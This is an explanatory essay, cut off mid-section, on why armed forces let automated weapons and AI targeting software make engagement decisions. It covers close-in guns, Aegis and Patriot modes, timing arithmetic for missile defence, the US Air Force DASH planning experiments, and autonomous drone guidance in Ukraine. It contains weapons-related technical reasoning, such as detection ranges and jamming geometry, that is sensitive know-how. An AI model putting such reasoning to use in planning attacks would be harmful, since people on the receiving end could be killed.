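# Why armed forces let machines decide when to fire: speed, the pressure to delegate, and human responsibility

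## What an engagement decision is, and how people give it up

Many warships carry a close-in weapon, a fast-firing gun that is the last defence against missiles and aircraft. On American ships this is usually the Phalanx, which aims by radar and computer. The crew can fire it on command or switch it to an automatic mode, in which it searches for incoming objects, picks out those that meet its criteria for a threat and shoots at them with no further order. This mode exists because a missile that has got past the ship's longer-range defences may arrive before anyone can look at a screen, decide whether it is a threat and approve a shot.

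On 30 January 2024, a missile came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). The defence official who confirmed this would not explain why the gun made the intercept when the ship carried longer-range weapons. Lendon, in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, put the gun's rate of fire at up to 4,500 rounds a minute. Whichever mode the crew had selected that night, they had little time to deliberate with a missile so close.

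Switching such a gun to automatic lets a machine decide whether to fire. Armed forces have done this for decades at sea and in air defence, and they now face the same choice with drones and with software that proposes targets. Saying that a machine decides means that the criteria in its software and the data from its sensors, rather than a person, determine whether the weapon fires. It doesn't imply that the machine thinks.

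### The decision and the steps around it

An engagement decision is a decision by a person or machine to use a weapon against a particular target at a particular time. A captain who sails into a danger zone and has the gun loaded has made important decisions, but not yet an engagement decision. The engagement decision is the middle step in what soldiers call the kill chain: finding a target, identifying it, deciding whether to strike it, striking it and assessing the result.

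Machines can do much of the work in the kill chain without making the engagement decision. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, cites Project Maven, a Pentagon programme whose software searched drone imagery for Islamic State targets and passed what it found to people, who made the decision. Software that finds, ranks or recommends targets but leaves the formal decision to a person is called a decision-support system.

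Writers on the subject usually describe a person's role in relation to a loop. A person is in the loop when each engagement needs their approval, and on the loop when they watch the weapon and can stop it. People are out of the loop when no one can intervene in time.

Sources apply these labels differently. The American Security Project puts the Phalanx in its autonomous mode on the loop, since a person may still abort. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) puts the same gun out of the loop, along with automatic sentry guns and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence, because people monitor and react so much more slowly than the machine. Both classifications are reasonable, because a supervisor of the same weapon can be on the loop when a threat is slow enough to leave time to press the stop button, and out of it when the threat is faster. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* similarly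 notes that the loop positions are not agreed legal categories, and that the real degree of control depends on how a force deploys the system and whether the operator can step in before the shot.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system without mentioning a loop, as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The International Committee of the Red Cross uses nearly the same definition. The directive also requires that designs allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its 2012 version said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the missing word, but the newer glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference.

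A weapon that can pick and attack targets without its operator counts as autonomous even if the operator can override it, so a Phalanx in automatic mode qualifies. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still track and identify objects, rank the selected targets, choose when to fire and guide itself to them.

Whether the operator has selected the target then depends largely on what counts as a specific group. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but a model of tank does not. An operator who sends a missile against a particular column of tanks has selected the targets himself. If he sends it to look for any tank of a certain type, he has left the selection to the missile, even though he named the type.

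The definition depends on what a person still does, so it can cover more than aircraft and munitions. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by CSIS, another Washington think tank, Bondar and Mande argue that it should expressly cover the software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike, even if the missile fired is an ordinary one. The wording above dates from January 2023 and may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to issue an update of the directive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favoured an update over a rewrite.

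### Boyd's cycle

Most arguments for speed go back to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described fighting as a cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act (OODA). A fighter pilot sees an enemy aircraft turn, works out what the turn means, chooses a manoeuvre and flies it. That changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. The enemy pilot is going through the same steps. The pilot who completes the cycle faster acts on current information, while the slower one responds to a situation that has already changed and falls further behind with each cycle. The idea spread well beyond air combat. According to *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020), US Marine Corps doctrine uses the cycle to describe the basic sequence of command and control.

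Simonetti and Tripodi expect machines to make observing, orienting and acting much faster, but they want a person to keep control of deciding, which they think calls for judgment and professional experience. The person then becomes the slowest part of the cycle. Suppose a cycle takes 100 seconds and the commander spends 20 of them deciding. If machines cut the other 80 seconds to 8, the whole cycle falls to 28 seconds, and the commander's 20 make up about 70 per cent of it. Making the cycle much faster still would mean shortening the decision itself. Some military writers call the result "hyperwar", fighting in which human decisions have almost vanished from the cycle.

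Boyd's model supports this less than its users sometimes suppose. He put the most weight on orientation, which means making sense of what one sees. If that understanding is wrong, a faster cycle only leads to the mistake sooner.

### Three ways of handing the decision over

A person with authority over an engagement decision delegates it by letting a machine make it. The most obvious way is to switch on an automatic mode. When a ship's crew does this, they decide that the gun may fire at whatever meets its criteria until further notice, without knowing which object that will be or whether there will be one. Their judgment may be sound, but it is about the situation rather than a particular target. They judge that missiles are likely, that no friendly helicopter is about to land, and that the sky around the ship holds little else the gun could mistake for a missile.

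Pre-authorisation moves the person further from the firing. A commander approves a class of targets in advance, within a set area and period, such as any air-defence radar inside a given box for the next two hours. This overlaps with automatic mode, in which a gun also works through a class of targets. But a ship's crew are usually sitting next to their gun and can switch it off when an airliner appears on the radar. A commander who has approved a class of targets may be far away, and the approval may cover many weapons at once, some of them out of radio contact. The facts the commander relied on can change before anything fires.

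In a Russian drone strike in Ukraine, people may have chosen the place to attack and left the choice of target to software. The strike killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by Outlook India, operators directed the drone towards the gas station, and onboard software then selected the specific object to hit, which investigators believe was the propane tanks. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* adds that the drone apparently had no antenna for communicating with an operator, from which Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it was guiding itself. The evidence is wreckage and one side's interpretation of it, so what the Russian operators meant the drone to look for can only be inferred.

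The remaining way people give up the decision does not change the formal arrangements. A decision-support system recommends a target, and a person approves it without examining it. Formally, the person is still in the loop, and the weapon then used counts as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09 because an operator selected the target. In practice, the software selected it, and the person would have approved a different target too.

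It is hard to tell from outside when this is happening. US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its operation against Iran in early 2026, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Homeland Security News Wire credits AI-assisted systems with part of that speed. The average alone doesn't show how carefully people reviewed the targets, since many teams work in parallel and may have vetted some targets well before the first day. But at that pace, approval could become a formality without anyone having planned it.

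### In what sense the choice is voluntary

Delegating the decision to fire is voluntary in the limited sense that a person with authority chooses to do it. A gun that fires because of an electrical fault involves no delegation, and neither does a drone that the enemy has hijacked. The choice can be voluntary even when the alternative is bad. A captain who expects a salvo of missiles can leave the gun on manual, but doing so makes losing the ship much more likely. Few captains would accept that risk, and few people would blame them for delegating.

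The captain's options also depend on what other people chose earlier. Officials chose the gun, planners sent the ship within range of the missiles, and a superior wrote the rules on when the crew may use the automatic setting. By the time somebody reaches for the switch, people who never saw the missile may already have made most of the choices. Giving up the decision is even less voluntary when an operator approves the software's proposals without examining them. He can fall into this habit without ever choosing to, and may sincerely believe that he is the one deciding.

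Armies have always delegated decisions, but to people. Simonetti and Tripodi trace one tradition of delegation, Auftragstaktik, through the Prussian and German armies. Under it, the commander sets the aim and junior officers choose how to reach it. Because a gun, unlike a junior officer, neither brings judgment to the task nor answers for the outcome, delegation to machines raises the fear of a responsibility gap, in which a machine's action causes harm but no person meets the usual conditions of responsibility.

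### Adams's argument of 2001

Thomas Adams doubted that the choice would stay open for long. In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, Adams (2001) argued that weapons were becoming too fast, small and numerous, and the environment they create too complex, for people to direct. The US Army War College's quarterly *Parameters* published the article in 2001 and again in 2011.

The four properties undermine human control in different ways. Speed leaves no time for a person to approve anything. Small size makes a weapon hard to see and follow. Large numbers overwhelm an operator, who can watch only so many things at once. Complexity is the hardest to remedy, because even a person with plenty of time may be unable to foresee what an order will do when hundreds of systems are reacting to one another. A remedy for one property may not help with the others. Hiring more operators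 would help with numbers, but it wouldn't give a crew more time to respond to a missile a few seconds away.

Twenty-five years on, Adams's forecast has partly come true. Close-in guns fit it well, but navies had those before Adams wrote. Drones fit it less well. Bondar and Mande put their share of strike missions in Ukraine at roughly 80 per cent on both sides, but a commander still makes the engagement decision in a typical mission. They also hold that no force has fielded a drone that handles everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, though they think Russia has come closest. People who follow the field still describe human control as disappearing. In October 2026 Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, told reporters that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making", which implies that it has not yet done so (dpa-AFX, *AI On Track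 To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*).

Adams's argument also has a gap, because people who cannot direct a weapon in flight can still decide whether to build it, buy it or switch it on. If Adams was right about the weapons, the human decision moves earlier, when the person knows less about what the weapon will hit. This raises the questions of why people who can see this still find the choice so tempting, and who is responsible for an engagement when the last human decision came before there was a target.

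## How much time a person has to decide, and how much a machine needs

Armed forces are tempted to delegate the decision to fire partly because people can have little time to make it. The time budget of an engagement runs from the first detection of a target to the last moment at which firing can still succeed. For a missile attack on a ship, it can be roughly estimated with simple arithmetic. It depends heavily on the missile's speed, so a crew may sensibly keep the decision in one attack and delegate it to a machine in another.

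### Working out the time budget

Suppose a missile flies towards a warship just above the waves. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides the missile until it comes over the horizon. With heights in metres and the distance in kilometres, the usual approximation is:

distance to the horizon = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

The factor 4.12 allows for the slight bending of radar waves in the atmosphere. For a radar 20 metres above the sea and a missile at 5 metres, the formula gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 km. A more powerful radar on the same mast would not detect the missile any sooner.

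Suppose also that the ship has to hit the missile while it is still at least 8 km away. The missile covers 19.6 km between the horizon and that point. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 65 seconds. One flying at 850 metres per second, about two and a half times the speed of sound, takes about 23 seconds.

The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Their interceptor, averaging 900 metres per second, needs almost 9 seconds to cover 8 km, so they must launch it that long before the intercept. Before anyone can judge the threat, the radar must detect it several times and a computer must join the echoes into a track showing its course and speed. We assume that track formation takes 8 seconds.

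| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to 8 km from the ship | 65.3 s | 23.1 s |
| Interceptor's flight | −8.9 s | −8.9 s |
| Time budget | 56.4 s | 14.2 s |
| Track formation | −8.0 s | −8.0 s |
| Left for the decision | 48.4 s | 6.2 s |

The faster missile is less than three times as fast as the slower one, but it leaves only about an eighth of the time to decide, because track formation and the interceptor's flight together take 17 seconds in both cases. A missile flying at about 1,160 metres per second would leave a crew with this radar and interceptor no time to decide.

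Suppose several missiles arrive together and one operator has to approve each shot. If each decision takes 5 seconds, the operator can deal with nine of the slower missiles but only one of the faster ones. A computer that compares tracks with stored criteria needs a small fraction of a second for each, so a larger number of missiles hardly delays its decisions until the radar or the launchers can't keep up.

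A close-in gun has even less time. USS Gravely's gun hit its target within a nautical mile of the ship. A missile covers that last mile in about 6 seconds at 300 metres per second, and in about 2 seconds at 850 metres per second.

### What a person can do in a few seconds

Pressing a key when a light comes on takes most people a fifth to a quarter of a second. Psychologists call this simple reaction time. Choice reaction time, when there are several lights and each has its own key, is longer. In 1952 the British psychologist William Edmund Hick found that it grows with the logarithm of the number of options:

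T = b × log₂(n + 1)

Here T is the reaction time, n is the number of equally likely options and b is a constant that depends on the person and the task. The added 1 stands for the possibility that no signal comes. If b is 0.2 seconds, a person reacts in 0.2 seconds with one option, 0.4 with three and 0.6 with seven.

Even with seven options, reacting would take only a tenth of the 6.2 seconds available against the fast missile. But Hick's law describes practised responses to clear signals. An operator looking at a radar track has to work out whether it is a missile, an airliner or the ship's own helicopter, and this takes most of the time.

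A common model of this work, by the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Each level depends on the one before, so an operator who is still reading the screen can't yet judge where a target is heading.

People need several seconds to rebuild this understanding after passive monitoring. The best measurements come from drivers who had to take over from an automated car. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, drivers with less than about 3 seconds could not form even a minimal picture of the situation. Drivers with more time understood more, with smaller gains after about 7 seconds.

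In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy organisation, used a figure from the middle of this range to propose a five-second legal minimum. The group concedes that there is little research on weapon operators themselves. Driving is an imperfect substitute, since a driver looks up at a familiar kind of road, while a weapon operator looks at symbols for objects he can't see. However, the operator may already have been following the screen, when a driver would have been reading a book.

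The result of the worked example still depends heavily on where in the range the decision time falls. The operator could deal with two of the fast missiles if each decision took 3 seconds, but couldn't finish with the first if it took 7.

Attention also fades during a watch. *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?* (Herr 2015) describes an Air Force study in which service members watched a screen and judged whether small aircraft icons were flying towards or away from each other. Their accuracy fell by about 5 per cent with each ten minutes after the first ten, and when the task ended at 40 minutes it was 85 per cent of its starting level. A watch at sea lasts for hours, and most of it is less eventful than a laboratory task.

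An automatic mode makes this worse because it leaves the operator little to do except watch, and then requires him to act when he has the least time to catch up. Fatigue adds to the problem. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a hypothetical operator who has been awake for 18 hours and is under fire when the request for approval appears, with seconds to respond. It argues that a click from this operator probably adds little judgment to what a commander decided beforehand.

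### Automatic modes, and what people set in advance

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, said in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that around 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. He said most of these systems, such as the Phalanx, follow fixed rules.

The Phalanx has one radar for searching and another for tracking. In automatic mode, its computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether its speed is within limits set by the crew, and whether its course could bring it to the ship. None of these checks shows whether an aircraft is friendly. Once the gun fires, the radar follows both the target and the outgoing rounds so the computer can correct the aim.

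The Aegis combat system on American destroyers and cruisers connects the ship's radar to missiles that can intercept targets far from the ship. The USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, was an Aegis cruiser. Crews write conditional rules for the system, which the navy calls doctrine statements. A rule might cover any detected object that approaches from a certain direction, above a certain speed and below a certain height. In the most automatic setting, the system fires at whatever satisfies the rules unless someone stops it. In other settings, a person launches the missiles. Writing rules gives the crew more control than a single switch would, but they have to foresee the situations in which each rule will apply.

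Patriot, a land-based defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles, offers a similar choice. In semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends a shot and an operator must order it. In automatic mode, the computer launches missiles by itself, and the operator can only intervene. The crew select the mode beforehand, along with the areas to defend, the corridors for friendly aircraft and the characteristics the computer uses to classify a track.

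Americans for Responsible Innovation estimates that Aegis and Patriot supervisors have only a few seconds to decide. If the group's figures for driving also apply to these crews, that is sometimes too short for a supervisor to understand what he is supervising. Manual modes don't necessarily give operators enough time either. When a Patriot shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003, its operator had less than ten seconds from detection to impact.

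Crews of armoured vehicles have the least time to decide. Active protection systems such as Israel's Trophy and Iron Fist use radar on the vehicle to detect an incoming rocket or anti-tank missile and launch a countermeasure, all within milliseconds. A rocket fired from 100 metres away, at an average of 200 metres per second, arrives in half a second. A soldier would need nearly half of that time just to react, without thinking. The crew decide only whether to switch the system on, and their commander decides whether infantry may walk beside a vehicle that could fire without warning. A land-based gun that defends camps against rockets and mortar shells must respond within seconds, which still leaves little time for discussion.

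Besides speed, automatic systems of this kind have the advantage that their targets, shells and rockets in flight, have no one aboard. A mistaken shot at one is therefore less serious than a mistaken shot at an aircraft. Debris can still injure people, and the computer can misclassify an aircraft as a missile, but a system that fires only at small, fast objects already on course for a vehicle has fewer chances to make a terrible mistake.

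Commanders can set limits for wider missions too. Air defenders have long used three standing orders, and Blaze Media's *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (2026) proposes applying them to autonomous weapons. Under "weapons hold", a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. "Weapons tight" allows it to fire at targets it has positively identified as hostile, and "weapons free" at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. The proposal would let autonomous weapons attack warships in the Taiwan Strait under one of the looser orders, but would require a person to authorise each engagement in central Tehran.

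Its case for the strait assumes that few civilian ships would be there and that warships would be easy to tell apart. In peacetime the strait is full of merchant shipping, so somebody would have to confirm that it had emptied. The three orders also don't cover how well a machine identifies targets. A soldier and a drone under "weapons tight" follow the same rule, but it works only as well as each can recognise what is hostile.

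Small Wars Journal gives a more detailed example of pre-authorisation, in which a commander approves attacks on enemy armoured vehicles within a fixed area for one hour. The commander also sets the target characteristics, the confidence the software must reach before it fires and the procedure for aborting. Human judgment does shape the mission through these limits.

### Timing people against software

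The US Air Force has run a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) to measure how much time software saves. The participants are mostly battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and assign weapons during a fight. For two weeks in Las Vegas, they sit with software developers who build tools for one part of the battle managers' work and test them in simulated combat. The experiments timed the planning that comes before an engagement decision, and none of them let software fire a weapon.

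In the first experiment, in 2025, American and Canadian staff worked through a scenario by themselves and then through a similar one with AI tools. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reported that staff using the tools made decisions seven times faster and produced three times as many valid solutions. Col. Christopher Cannon, who led the programme, said the software made errors at about the same rate as people. In the Air Force's own release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), he also claimed that machine support could improve the quality of decisions. Practice or an easier second scenario may explain part of the gain, since the staff always worked without the tools first and the two scenarios were different.

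DASH 2, held in July 2025, was about choosing a weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Six companies and one military team took part. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people.

Officers gave different figures for the speedup. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Col. John Ohlund, Cannon's successor, put it at 16 times, and an airman recalled that the process had taken about ten minutes without the software. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Maj. Gen. Robert Claude said that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes while the software produced ten in about 8 seconds, which makes the software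 about 400 times faster per plan. Ohlund and Claude were probably measuring different things, and neither ratio includes the time a person needs to check the results.

Checking the machine's plans matters because some were wrong, and Claude described the mistakes as subtle, which makes them hard to catch. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of a plan that proposed infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. If an officer spends one minute checking each of the ten machine plans, the work takes a little over ten minutes, against 16 for writing three plans by hand. The officer still saves time and has more plans to choose from, but the software loses most of its 400-fold speed advantage.

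Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No one can read that many, so in practice the software has to rank them and the person looks at the top of the list. One tool's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time, so about 90 of every 300 would be invalid. The Air Force expected a single correction to raise the valid share above 90 per cent.

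British personnel joined the Americans and Canadians for DASH 3 in September 2025, and the problems became harder. Participants had to combine air, sea, space, cyber and electronic operations, for example to protect a disabled ship. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reported that the software produced plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. The report found that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made.

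In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund himself listed reasons for caution about this result. The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most participants knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, which people misremembered under pressure. The company with the best tool had converted all this material into a form its software could process.

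Comparing people's overall results with those of the best tool is also unfair to the people, because the best human team might have done much better than 48 per cent. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and writing a course of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. DASH 3 shows that software can beat tired and overloaded people at a task that consists largely of keeping many facts in mind, but not how the same people would do on problems they had trained for.

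The Air Force then combined tools from the first three experiments in a larger one, called MASH, in May 2026. A captain quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (2026) recalled that one task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the software they completed five or six in that time. This is one participant's estimate, and the article gives no figures for the quality of the plans. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was continuing, but that early trends matched the previous sprints. Another DASH, with more ambiguous problems, followed in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes its design but reports no times or error rates.

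### When the decision is the slow part

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief also describes the human decision-maker as the slowest part of the cycle, but only in certain kinds of operation. Its most developed example is cyber defence, where both attack and defence consist of software. Missiles and aircraft, by contrast, have to cross physical distances. In the worked example, no computer can shorten the interceptor's flight or make the radar detect a missile below the horizon.

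The human decision is the bottleneck when everything else is ready, such as when a fast missile is already on the screen and an interceptor is in the launcher. The same happens when many slower targets arrive at once, even if an operator would have had time to decide on any one of them alone. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* describes this second problem in Ukraine, where there are more targets than any operator can review.

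At other times, better sensors would help more than a faster decision. The missile at 850 metres per second left the operator 6.2 seconds to decide. If an aircraft at 3,000 metres carried the radar, the horizon would move out to about 235 km, and the crew would have about 250 seconds, provided that the ship could use the aircraft's data. Even without an aircraft, a machine that formed the track in 4 seconds instead of 8 would give the operator 10.2 seconds, enough for two 5-second decisions.

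Most of the time a long-range attack takes is flight time. A cruise missile that travels 1,000 km at 250 metres per second is in the air for about 67 minutes. If the commander decides in one second instead of a minute, the missile arrives less than 2 per cent sooner. That makes no difference if the target is a bridge. It might if the target is a mobile launcher, but the launcher will still have had an hour to move before the missile arrives. Planning speed matters more when a weapon is already close to the target. If a launcher stays in place for ten minutes, a plan that takes 19 minutes comes too late, while one that takes a minute may not.

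The supply of interceptors also limits how much speed helps. A battery with 16 interceptors ready to fire will use them all in 80 seconds if an operator approves one every 5 seconds. An automatic mode could empty the launchers faster, but the battery would then have to wait for a reload. When interceptors are scarce, the harder decision is which targets to leave alone, and speed doesn't help much with that.

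All this counts against the claim in a US Marine Corps article, DVIDS's *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time* (2026), that decision speed is "the ultimate arbiter of victory". Herr gives an older case in which the armed forces misjudged what was holding them back. In the 1960s, American planners expected radar and missiles to make dogfighting skill unimportant, but over Vietnam the Navy and the Air Force were each losing one aircraft for every two they shot down. The Air Force concentrated on better missiles and aircraft, and its ratio did not improve. The Navy founded the TOPGUN school to train its pilots, and from 1970 to 1973 it shot down more than 12 aircraft for each one it lost. The two services did not always fight under the same conditions, so training may not explain the whole difference, but the Air Force clearly needed more than better technology.

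A speaker at a workshop of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, suggested that the skill of future commanders may lie in knowing when to move quickly and when to move slowly. This is hard because a commander often can't tell in advance which a situation will require.

### What a few seconds of doubt are worth

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, uses his own mistake to argue for keeping people in the decision to fire. In August 2009, his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was following his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

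A person with good sensors, good soldiers and good communications still got it wrong. Ramos accepts that software might have helped by combining the reports and pointing out contradictions, but he objects to letting it make the decision. In his view "AI computes; it does not judge", and fighting on the ground calls for judgment because the evidence is so ambiguous. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers have to infer what the child intends from behaviour and context, and Ramos doubts that more data or computing power will let a machine do the same. He concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less ambiguity.

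His evidence doesn't establish that machines will never be able to tell a playing child from a bomber. His story shows that people make such mistakes too, and a machine would be the better choice if it made fewer of them. But the argument doesn't depend on machines never being able to do this. If software can't yet tell the two apart, a soldier who watches for another ten seconds may see the child pick up a ball.

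Extra time helps only if it can bring new information. In Ramos's firefight all the reports agreed, so rereading them for ten more seconds would probably have changed nothing, but using that time to ask another platoon for its exact position might have. A person who doubts the first reports can look for evidence they left out. A weapon that fires as soon as its criteria are met leaves no time for this, unless its designers have built in a condition that makes it wait.

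In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a warning from a new satellite system that the United States had launched a handful of nuclear missiles. Herr recounts that Petrov thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles, that ground radars did not confirm the launch and that he knew the new system could be wrong. He declared a false alarm. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov's strongest reason, the small number of missiles, depended on a judgement about American strategy that the warning system could not make. He also had time to wait for the radars without losing the chance to respond, because intercontinental missiles take about half an hour to arrive.

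Whether a crew should wait before firing depends on how much harm the delay could do. Suppose that 100 objects look like enemy targets, but 10 of them are civilian. If the crew wait half a minute before each shot, they recognise 5 of the 10 civilians, but 8 of the 90 real enemies get away. On a city street, soldiers can often find an escaped enemy again, so sparing five civilians is well worth the delay. If the 90 are missiles heading for a ship, the same delay would be disastrous, because the eight that the crew fail to shoot down may kill hundreds of sailors.

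Fear of deciding too slowly easily spreads to situations where people have more time. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, writes that China's efforts to speed up its decisions have increased the fear that hesitation may become a strategic liability. Hesitation is already a liability for the crew with 6.2 seconds to decide. But a platoon looking at a figure in a window may have much longer, and an order to decide at the speed of missile defence would take that time away for no good reason.

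## Lost radio links and too few operators

A drone pilot attacking a parked truck may have several minutes to decide whether to fire, far longer than the crew of a ship under missile attack. The pilot can still lose control of the decision if the radio link fails before the drone reaches the truck, or if there are so many drones to watch that most get no attention. Both problems give armed forces a reason to let software complete the attack, even when a person has enough time to decide.

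### How a pilot loses a drone

A remotely piloted drone depends on two radio signals, one carrying its camera's picture to the pilot and the other carrying the pilot's commands back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and if the noise is much stronger than the commands, the drone's receiver can't pick them out. In open air, a radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 8 km from the drone and a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter is 800 metres from it, the jammer's signal arrives 100 times stronger. Defenders put jammers near the things they want to protect, so the link tends to fail towards the end of the flight.

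Over long distances, the link can fail without jamming. The horizon formula for a ship's radar also works for a pilot's antenna. If the antenna is 4 metres above flat, bare ground, a drone flying at 100 metres stays above the horizon for about 49 km. But the drone has to descend to hit its target. If the target is 25 km away, the drone drops below the horizon at about 17 metres, and the pilot loses the picture just before impact. Trees, hills and buildings block the signal sooner. Roman Svitan, a Ukrainian military expert, told Komersant that automatic guidance is spreading for the same two reasons, jamming and the radio horizon.

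The enemy can also break the link by killing the pilot. Pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine, according to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, New York Times, 2026). Ukraine rewards its units for confirmed hits with points they can spend on equipment. One aim of this scheme is to destroy Russian drone crews, according to *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (Military Times, 2026).

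### From steering to choosing

Terminal guidance is the usual remedy for a link that fails near the end of the flight. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the screen and marks it. Software then tracks the marked object in the camera's picture and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails. The pilot still decides to engage, and under Directive 3000.09 the drone would count as semi-autonomous. Meduza's *NYT* (August 2026) described this as the only use of machine vision to have reached a large scale in the war. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard similarly listed tracking, assisted navigation and visual locking as the functions already in use.

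The best available figures on hit rates come from Kateryna Bondar's CSIS report *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which puts the success rate at around 10 to 20 per cent for drones that a pilot steers all the way and around 70 to 80 per cent for drones that can navigate the final approach themselves. The report rests on dozens of interviews, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, and nobody measured these rates in a controlled trial. A strike could also count as a success if the drone landed within a "reasonable radius" of the target rather than on a specific point. Bondar says strikes become three to four times as likely to succeed, which fits only a starting rate near 20 per cent, since a rise from 10 to 70 per cent would be sevenfold.

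Even the smallest of these gains would matter a great deal to a unit short of pilots. Raising the hit rate from 20 to 70 per cent cuts the average number of flights needed for each hit from five to fewer than one and a half.

In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a government body that supports defence companies, ran their first large trial of terminal guidance against moving ground targets. According to РБК-Украина's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026), each drone had to fly 2 km, lock onto a moving vehicle from more than 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed.

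A guidance module that hits 75 per cent of the time would pass such a test about 84 per cent of the time, so Bondar's figures would predict roughly six passes out of seven. But a module that hits 60 per cent of the time would pass about 65 per cent of the time, and seven companies are too few to distinguish between the two hit rates. The pass mark also doesn't show how well a good pilot would have done on the same course.

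In 2024, about 10,000 of the drones Ukraine bought, or 0.5 per cent, had AI terminal guidance. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted such guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. The military probably fell well short of that goal. The defence ministry counted a tenfold rise in AI-guided strikes during 2026 (Defense Daily, *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*). Unless total strikes also rose steeply, no more than a tenth can have been AI-guided at the start of that year.

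As the software improves, the pilot selects the target earlier. Bondar reports that the range at which the software can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat. At 25 metres per second, a drone covers 300 metres in 12 seconds and 1 km in 40. If the link fails just after the pilot locks on to a truck at 1 km, and a civilian car pulls up beside it half a minute later, nobody can call off the attack. The pilot selected the target, but from a picture that is 40 seconds old by the time the drone arrives.

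In the next stage, software also chooses the target. A planner gives the drone a route or area, along with a list of things to attack, and the software picks one. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes a Russian drone of this kind, the V2U. Ukrainian analysts found no parts in it for communicating with an operator, but found a computer powerful enough to recognise objects. In combat, V2Us appeared to select targets independently and to fly in groups, using visual markings to stay together.

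This step delegates the decision to attack to software, though it may be a small change technically. Software that can recognise trucks well enough to suggest them to a pilot can also attack them without the pilot.

### How many drones one person can run

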